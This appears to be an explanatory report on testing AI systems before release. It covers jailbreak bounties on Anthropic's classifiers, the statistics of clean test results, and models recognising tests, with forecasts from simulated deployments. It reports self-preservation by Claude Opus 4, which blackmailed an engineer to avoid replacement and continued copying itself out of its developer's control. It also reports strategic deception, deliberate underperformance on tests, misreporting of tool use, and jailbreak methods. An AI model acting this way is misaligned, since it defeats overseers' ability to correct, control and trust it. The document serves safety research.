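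An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards typically gave. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the most successful participant succeeded on six across all their reports. The team found that many of the best-scoring reports had exploited weaknesses in the grading, and it believes their answers were less useful than the scores suggested.

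One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens of a reply after the classifier had flagged it as harmful. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, which was in the surrounding software.

The prototype's more basic problem was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team had chosen to put robustness first and acknowledges that this rate was impractically high.

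### The updated version and the public demo

Anthropic then built an updated version that customers might tolerate. It expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds for blocking and based the classifiers on a cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

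Anthropic first tested this version automatically. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get past classifiers, succeeded 86% of the time against the model without classifiers and 4.4% with them. According to Sharma and colleagues, no single transformation used to create the prompts was enough to get answers to all ten test questions.

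From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answered in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The other two had not used a single method general enough to meet the contest's definition.

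Within a week, people found weaknesses that testing with synthetic prompts had not revealed, although the two tests used different questions. The result was consistent with Anthropic's original claims, since the announcement had warned that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak.

### Why the two trials are not a clean comparison

It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic weakened the filter when it reduced the refusals. But much else changed between the trials.

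| | Prototype trial | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 183 active, all invited | 339, open to the public |
| Duration | Two months, over 3,000 hours | One week, about 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | For most of the trial, one retry after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader that participants could use as they went |
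| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of answers | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with newer classifiers |

The demo's grader alone may have made attacks much easier, because participants could quickly find out whether an answer was detailed enough and adjust their approach. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to see if they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo, whereas in a live service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filter and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. The company says both conditions made the demo easier to beat than a real deployment.

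The demo's prizes encouraged people to be first, and Anthropic announced them only on the third day. The prototype trial paid for partial success, so participants could earn money without looking for a universal jailbreak. Chance could also explain the difference, since people found only one universal jailbreak in the demo and none in the prototype trial.

Sharma and colleagues tested a 10% sample of the attacks from the prototype trial against several versions of the system. About 14% worked against a model protected only by its own training, compared with 0.5% against the prototype's two classifiers. Even fewer worked against classifiers built with the updated method, which refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. But the attackers had designed these attempts for the prototype and could not adapt them to the newer classifiers, so the team warns that the figures may not be fully representative.

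To isolate the effect of strictness, Anthropic would need to randomly assign similar participants to a strict or a loose filter and keep the questions, grader and prizes the same. The existing prototype trial showed that filters could make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but not that a filter that customers would accept could do the same.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of later versions against human red teamers. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

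| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation design, with separate checks on message and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads message and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

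The last-generation design had the same basic structure as the 2025 prototype, but its refusal rate was a tiny fraction of the prototype's. Four of its 13 vulnerabilities worked on all eight questions, and the people who found those four reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. A company that relied on the prototype's clean result would have badly misjudged this version.

The production-grade version uses signals from inside the guarded model as a first check and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The team measured its refusal rate on live traffic over a month.

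In this series, the version that refused the most traffic also had the most vulnerabilities per query. A better filter design can therefore sometimes stop more attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. The comparison isn't exact, because the versions guarded different Claude models, and the team changed half the questions and the reward structure before testing the last two versions. A rate based on one vulnerability is also imprecise.

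The results also depended on who the attackers were. In the bounty programme for the version with the lightweight first check, no participant found a single method that got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks, as one bug had in the prototype trial. They recommend testing the system end to end. They also recommend regular testing by people, because developers who rely only on synthetic attacks may tune a filter to a limited set of cases.

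### An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. When testers questioned it afterwards, it sometimes continued the deception.

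Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. It still advised Anthropic "against deploying this model either internally or externally", because the snapshot deceived so often when deception was useful. Anthropic released the finished model and published this advice in the model's system card.

Anthropic explains that the snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt. Early candidate models would readily help plan terrorist attacks if instructed to. This happened partly because Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. After restoring the data and making several other changes, the company considered the problem largely solved.

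Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. An overly obedient model would do badly on these tests. Anthropic also pointed to artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", that made the real risk hard to judge. But it attributed Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely" to obedience, and called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

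Anthropic had no test results from Apollo for the final model. It relied on its own tests, including an automated audit with similar scenarios, and concluded that the final model behaved roughly like its other released models in such situations. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final evaluations.

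Anthropic's own tests found that some troubling behaviour remained in the final model. In one scenario, Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's e-mails, which showed that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. Even when the e-mails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model's only choices were blackmail or accepting its replacement. In general, Anthropic found such extreme actions rare and hard to provoke, but more common than in earlier models.

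Another problem survived because ordinary training did little to discourage it. If the final model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's control, it usually continued. Anthropic added specific training against this only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company saw it as related to the model's excessive obedience, because the model was deferring to what it took to be its own earlier decisions.

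Much of the obedience was a version-specific flaw, because it came from a missing dataset that Anthropic could restore. The tendency to continue an escape was closer to a systemic flaw, because normal training did not remove it. Apollo's advice therefore probably overstated the danger of the released model, but nobody can say by how much without repeating the same tests.

The snapshot's obvious fault may also have made Apollo's test too reassuring by hiding other problems. The LessWrong post *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* argues that when an audit turns up many easy problems, nobody has time to look for the difficult ones. It also suggests that Anthropic may have blamed obedience for some findings that had other causes. If Apollo had repeated its tests on the final model, it could have measured how much of the deception disappeared with the obedience and looked for other causes of any that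 remained.

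## What does a clean result before release prove?

A clean result sets an upper limit on how often a system fails under the conditions of the test. It cannot show that the system never fails. In a product with millions of users, a failure rate below that limit could still mean thousands of failures a day.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests and each trial is independent of the others. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

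(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n trials can treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

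| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with ten million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The same reasoning works for hours of effort. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attacks on Anthropic's prototype classifiers, but that result is still consistent with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers would find three or four on average in the 3,700 hours of the later public demo. They found one, so the demo doesn't contradict the earlier result.

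The two results don't show that the later filter was weaker. If both filters were equally hard to break and attackers found one universal jailbreak in the combined 6,700 hours, there would be about a 55% chance (3,700/6,700) that they found it during the demo.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, that the failure rate stays the same, and that the testers notice every failure. Real tests rarely meet all four conditions.

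Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure we can learn much from a test about what happens outside its settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that each step from a model to a whole system to several interacting agents introduces more sources of variation.

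Repetition can make a test look larger than it is. If the retailer's engineers write 100 hostile e-mails and send each one 100 times, they have 10,000 trials but only 100 different e-mails. They learn a lot about those e-mails from a clean result. But as a sample of all the hostile e-mails that people might write, the test is closer to 100 trials, so the upper bound on the share that work reliably is about 3%.

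Missed failures also raise the upper bound on the failure rate. If an automated judge detects only 80% of failures, the 95% bound after 10,000 apparently clean trials is 3/(0.8 × 10,000), or 0.0375%. At ten million requests a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 3,750 failures a day.

Skilled attackers cause a more serious problem, because they don't choose their attempts at random. If one e-mail in a million would trigger a false refund, a random sample of 10,000 would miss the flaw 99% of the time. But a fraudster can study each refusal and change the next e-mail. Once one works, the fraudster can send it a thousand times or sell it to others. The failure rate then depends on how many people know about the flaw, which no sample of earlier e-mails can show.

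How much an hour of red teaming achieves depends on the attacker's skill and how long they have already spent on the system. An expert may achieve more in an hour than a beginner does in a week, and an attacker in their hundredth hour can use what they learned in the first 99. A thousand people who each give up after three hours therefore provide weak evidence about what one determined person could do in a year.

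### One prompt or a whole conversation

Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. Many safety tests send a model one prompt and grade one reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a structured test of a model). Anthropic objects to single-prompt tests because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually. The company says a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

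Kumari describes one of Anthropic's examples in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

Ten thousand clean single-prompt trials therefore limit the failure rate only for first replies. Even if every reply carried the same independent risk of 0.03%, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation with 20 replies would be:

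1 − (1 − 0.0003)²⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Gradual escalation makes later replies riskier than earlier ones, so the real figure could be much higher.

Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point, so each conversation counts as one trial. If testers run 1,000 conversations of ten replies each and see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% of conversations.

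The scoring can make a clean result misleading even when the conversations are realistic. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals as passes, but a person in crisis may need support and directions to human help. Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. It also cautions that an AI judge may pass a reply because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. A model may also do well because the test questions were in its training data.

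### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two independent teams can learn something that neither could learn alone. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in the retailer's release candidate and another finds 15, with 10 flaws on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of the flaws that exist. If its 15 flaws are half of the total, there are 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

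The teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so an estimated five remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the first team's finds are no easier for the second team to find than any other flaw. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 difficult ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 22 flaws, and about 16.6 of them are the same. The formula then gives:

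22 × 22 / 16.6 ≈ 29

The true number is 60. The teams agree mostly because they find the same easy flaws, and their agreement makes the search look nearly complete.

The estimate misses flaws that neither team can find, such as those that appear only in Polish e-mails when neither team speaks Polish. A retailer should therefore choose teams with different skills and methods, but it shouldn't divide the work between them, because that would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. If the teams had seven flaws in common instead of ten, it would rise from 30 to 43.

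AI companies already run exercises that could provide the numbers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The bounties ran from April to September 2026 and targeted the company's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic's goal was for the system to match or exceed what all the bounty participants found together. This comparison shows which method finds more flaws, but estimating how many both missed also requires a count of the flaws that both found.

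### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A clean test can provide more information than a list of passes. A language model may refuse a request 999 times and comply the next time, so two requests that each produced nothing harmful in one attempt can carry very different risks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

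They begin by measuring each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases, because most of the risk comes from a few very effective queries. To make the pattern easier to extend, they convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the top scores will often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then:

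ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The team estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to a much larger n and converts the resulting score back into a probability.

In an invented example, the worst query in 100 works once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 works once in 1,000 attempts (10⁻³). With ten times as many queries, the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method predicts the same proportional reduction each time the number of queries grows tenfold, giving 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would therefore work about 2% of the time, yet a test of 1,000 queries with one attempt each would probably have produced no failures.

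Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 queries, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with results from up to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. In a separate experiment, they used 100,000 system prompts and checked whether any led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose multiple-choice answers such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

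They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Typical error, new method | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the most effective query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries that work reliably, from 1,000 test queries | 6 | 11,000 |
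| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

Despite the 50-fold error, 72% of the forecasts for the most effective query were within a factor of ten, so the misses among the rest must have been very large. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. This matters because an underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

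Most of the chemical and biological forecasts estimated the probability of one exact harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but is unlike a real attack. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content. Here the method was right 75% of the time about whether the most effective query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

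The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts with attackers who adapt to the model or customers who start using it in a new way, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. The method can replace the rule of three's upper limit with an estimate, but it is no better than that rule at anticipating a fraudster who invents a new kind of e-mail.

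### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations depend on the model behaving the same way in the test as it does in use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and then even a million clean trials could be weak evidence of how it will behave with real customers.

Models often recognize that they are being tested, but the measured rate depends heavily on the method. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, detected that it was in a test 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured recognition in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the full transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements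 that it was in an alignment test. They also searched that reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model.

| Source of the conversation | Separate copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
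| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In some of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The value of a clean result depends heavily on how test recognition is measured. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so that only unrecognised trials count. If GPT-5.2 recognised scheming tests as often as its reasoning mentioned them, 7,320 of 10,000 clean trials would count, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.04% on how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognised them as often as the separate copy did, only one trial would count, and the test would prove almost nothing.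 The true recognition rate is hard to measure because a model can notice a test without mentioning it, but may also fail to notice one that it would identify if asked.

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though it doesn't always. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal signals so that it mentioned being tested less often. The rate of these mentions fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Unless the alteration itself caused the misaligned behaviour, the original clean result depended partly on the model's belief that it was being tested.

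When a model recognizes a test, the result can overstate the risk as well as understate it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company's experiments suggest that the gap is partly due to what a model thinks the test is measuring. A model might, for instance, treat a warning as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

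METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with much of the report but thought that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and concluded that similar behaviour might remain undetected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

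A model could also get a clean result by hiding a dangerous ability. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible for a model to perform badly on purpose in a test of such abilities, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice.

An analysis from Redwood Research argues that these weaknesses matter little for models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos, which seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. But its author is unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned model a year later, when companies may depend much more on the result.

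### Replaying real conversations

Building tests from real use can make them harder for models to recognise. Longterm Wiki dates OpenAI's first "production evaluations" of this kind to December 2025 and reports that models recognised them far less often than ordinary pre-release tests. Williams and colleagues developed the idea into a method they call deployment simulation.

The team takes conversations that users had with an earlier model and removes identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other AI graders count the known kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the results.

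The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 rarely treated the simulations as tests. The separate copy identified 5.1% of the simulations and 5.4% of the real conversations as tests. Metagaming appeared in 0.08% of the simulations and 0.12% of the real conversations.

This approach keeps the context of a long conversation, which a single-prompt test lacks, but the new model writes only one reply. The simulation therefore can't show whether the new model's own first four replies would have led the user somewhere different. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Still, Anthropic's simulated users are better suited to testing gradual escalation, because they respond to what the new model says.

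### How well the simulations predicted real behaviour

Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. They finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but used a method they had changed after the model's release.

The simulations predicted large changes well. When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. For those, the simulations were right in 12 of 13 cases, while the tests with difficult prompts were right in seven.

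Predicting the exact rate was harder. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a high correlation is easier to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In a more demanding comparison, the simulation came closer than a naive forecast of no change from the previous model for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and the team's planned statistical test did not show that it was better overall.

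The naive forecast did well partly because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was closer than the naive forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for three of the other nine. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change, but it most needs to know about large changes before release.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Over ten million replies, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of 170. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would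 have been about a factor of 2.5.

The method can also find problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it when the team later simulated that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when it ran the simulation.

Tools remain difficult to simulate. An unreleased agent could do real damage if testers let it act on live systems, so the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. When the simulator had little information, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%,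 close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since cautioned that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal the test, and that models are getting better at noticing them.

Outside researchers seldom have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried forecasting with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

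A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million, and replaying old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on a new tool. OpenAI therefore also uses AI agents that change tasks and environments to provoke rare misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

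The retailer could replay last year's customer e-mails through its release candidate, using a dummy payment system. If the agent handled 30,000 of them without a false refund, the rule of three would put the rate of false refunds for similar e-mails below about one in 10,000. But last year's customers were writing to human staff, so few would have had reason to hide instructions for an AI system in a complaint.

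## How early must testing happen to change the outcome?

A test can change what a developer releases only if the result arrives while the developer is still able and willing to act on it. Depending on the flaw, the retailer might need the result before it signs a contract with a payment company, trains its own model or opens the agent to customers. Early testing also costs money, and some early fixes are wasted because later changes would have removed the flaw anyway.

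### Do late fixes cost more?

Software engineers have believed for decades that a mistake becomes much more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program. Barry Boehm made the best-known case for this in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, using data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and other companies. On his chart, the cost of fixing a mistake in a large project rises about a hundredfold before delivery. The usual explanation is that later work depends on earlier work. If one sentence in the requirements is wrong, engineers may have to change hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

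The evidence for this belief is thin. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the citations and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's book or related work. It identified only nine sources based on real projects, and much of the underlying data was no longer available to check. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine references for the rising cost of errors. Only one, Boehm's book, used real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

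The team then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged their working time in detail and recorded when they had introduced and removed each defect. The team divided the time spent in each phase of removing defects by the number removed, so the figure included meetings and test runs as well as repairs. It counted a delay as making defects "very much" harder to fix if the time per defect in a late phase exceeded the total for all earlier phases. It found no consistent or substantial increase in effort from delay.

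Boehm may still be right about other kinds of projects. The median project in this study lasted about two months and produced 4,200 lines of code, and Boehm himself had reported a flatter curve for small projects. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work against a list and colleagues then inspect it. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed this method. They argue that it mainly improves record-keeping, but regular inspections may also have removed the mistakes that would have taken much more effort to fix later. The data covers only defects that developers fixed before delivery, and it measures the effort of fixing them, not harm to users.

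Some older evidence suggests that architecture deserves special attention. In a million-line missile defence system, changes to the design took about twice as much effort as changes during coding and testing, and costs rose only slowly in the later phases. Boehm credited a process that focused on removing architectural risks early. So the retailer can't assume that every late fix will cost a hundred times more, but it has reason to examine the connection between the mailbox and the payment system before building much on top of it.

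### What may differ for AI

Some parts of an AI system are much easier to change than others. Engineers can often patch a filter without changing the model. But if the fault is in the training data, the developer may have to retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, because the new version may behave differently in unrelated ways.

Even safeguards outside the model can require more than a patch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government red teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found. But when the testers developed a universal jailbreak that its detection methods missed, Anthropic restructured the safeguard architecture to address the whole class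 of weakness.

Developers can sometimes avoid retraining by containing a fault, as OpenAI did with the classifier that stops GPT-4o from imitating users' voices. Such a late fix may be much cheaper than a new training run. Developers can also retrain late, as Anthropic did when it restored a dataset to Claude Opus 4's training.

Menzies and colleagues studied mostly conventional software, such as banking systems and web portals, so their data can't show how much harder a problem in an AI system becomes to fix when it is found late. That probably depends more on whether the problem is in a filter or in the training than on whether it is found one month or the next.

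### Calculating the value of an early test

The retailer can estimate whether an early test is worth its price with this formula:

p·d·(s·L − E) − K

The invented figures below are for the design flaw that lets one model both read strangers' e-mail and approve payments.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the system has the flaw | 0.3 |
| d | Chance that the early test detects it, if it exists | 0.7 |
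| s | Chance that it would survive to release without an early fix | 0.9 |
| L | Cost if it survives, including later repairs and losses to fraud | €400,000 |
| E | Cost of fixing it early | €40,000 |
| K | Cost of the test | €30,000 |

The test finds the flaw with probability p·d, or 21%. When it does, the retailer spends €40,000 on a fix and avoids an expected late cost of 0.9 × €400,000, or €360,000. The net value is:

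0.3 × 0.7 × (€360,000 − €40,000) − €30,000 = €37,200

The test is worth running even though it will probably find nothing. With the other figures unchanged, it would break even at about a 13% chance of the flaw.

Fixing the problem with Dutch invoice dates early, by contrast, isn't worth the money. Suppose this flaw has only a 10% chance of surviving to release, would cost €20,000 if it did, and would cost €5,000 to fix now. The expected cost of leaving it is €2,000, so the retailer should leave the flaw alone and keep the failed example as a regression test. The retailer still pays for the early test but avoids spending more on a repair than it would be expected to save.

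The result depends heavily on L. For the design flaw, the early test breaks even when L is about €203,000, roughly five times the cost of an early fix. If a late fix cost the same as an early one and the flaw did no other harm, the retailer would lose money on the test, because it would be paying to fix a flaw that might have disappeared anyway. The finding by Menzies and colleagues therefore weakens the case for early testing when repair effort is the only cost. It matters less for the refund agent, because most of the late cost could be money that fraudsters have already taken.

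Testing earlier usually makes a fix cheaper but gives testers less to examine. The next table uses more invented figures to compare three tests for the same flaw, each on its own, keeping p at 0.3 and L at €400,000.

| Test | d | s | E | K | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the written design | 0.4 | 0.8 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €26,000 |
| Attack on the prototype | 0.7 | 0.9 | €40,000 | €30,000 | €37,200 |
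| Attack on the release candidate | 0.9 | 1.0 | €200,000 | €30,000 | €24,000 |

The prototype test has the highest value here because the flaw is visible by then and the retailer can still change the design cheaply. But if fixing the release candidate cost €100,000 instead of €200,000, testing it would be worth €51,000 and waiting until then would be the best choice. The retailer can't add up the three values to justify running all three tests, because a flaw fixed after the design review is no longer there for the later tests to find.

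The formula treats each flaw separately, but a real test may find several at once, and their combined value may justify its cost. The formula also assumes that an early fix works and that someone can put a price on L. A developer can estimate the cost of false refunds but would struggle to do the same for a stolen model that gives weapons advice, because nobody can recall the copies.

### How long outside testers have had

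Outside testers often see a model when there is little time left to change it. OpenAI gave evaluators six months for GPT-4, but by April 2025 it was giving them days, and sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless. Testers' own accounts vary more.

| Model | Tester | Reported access |
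|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint, one week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | "A relatively short time" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks before release |
| GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Joint work between May and August |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | An evaluation lasting two weeks |

METR had four weeks with GPT-5 a few months after the Financial Times report, so OpenAI did not limit every tester to "days" in 2025. These cases don't form a trend, because the testers had different aims and the models differed in capability.

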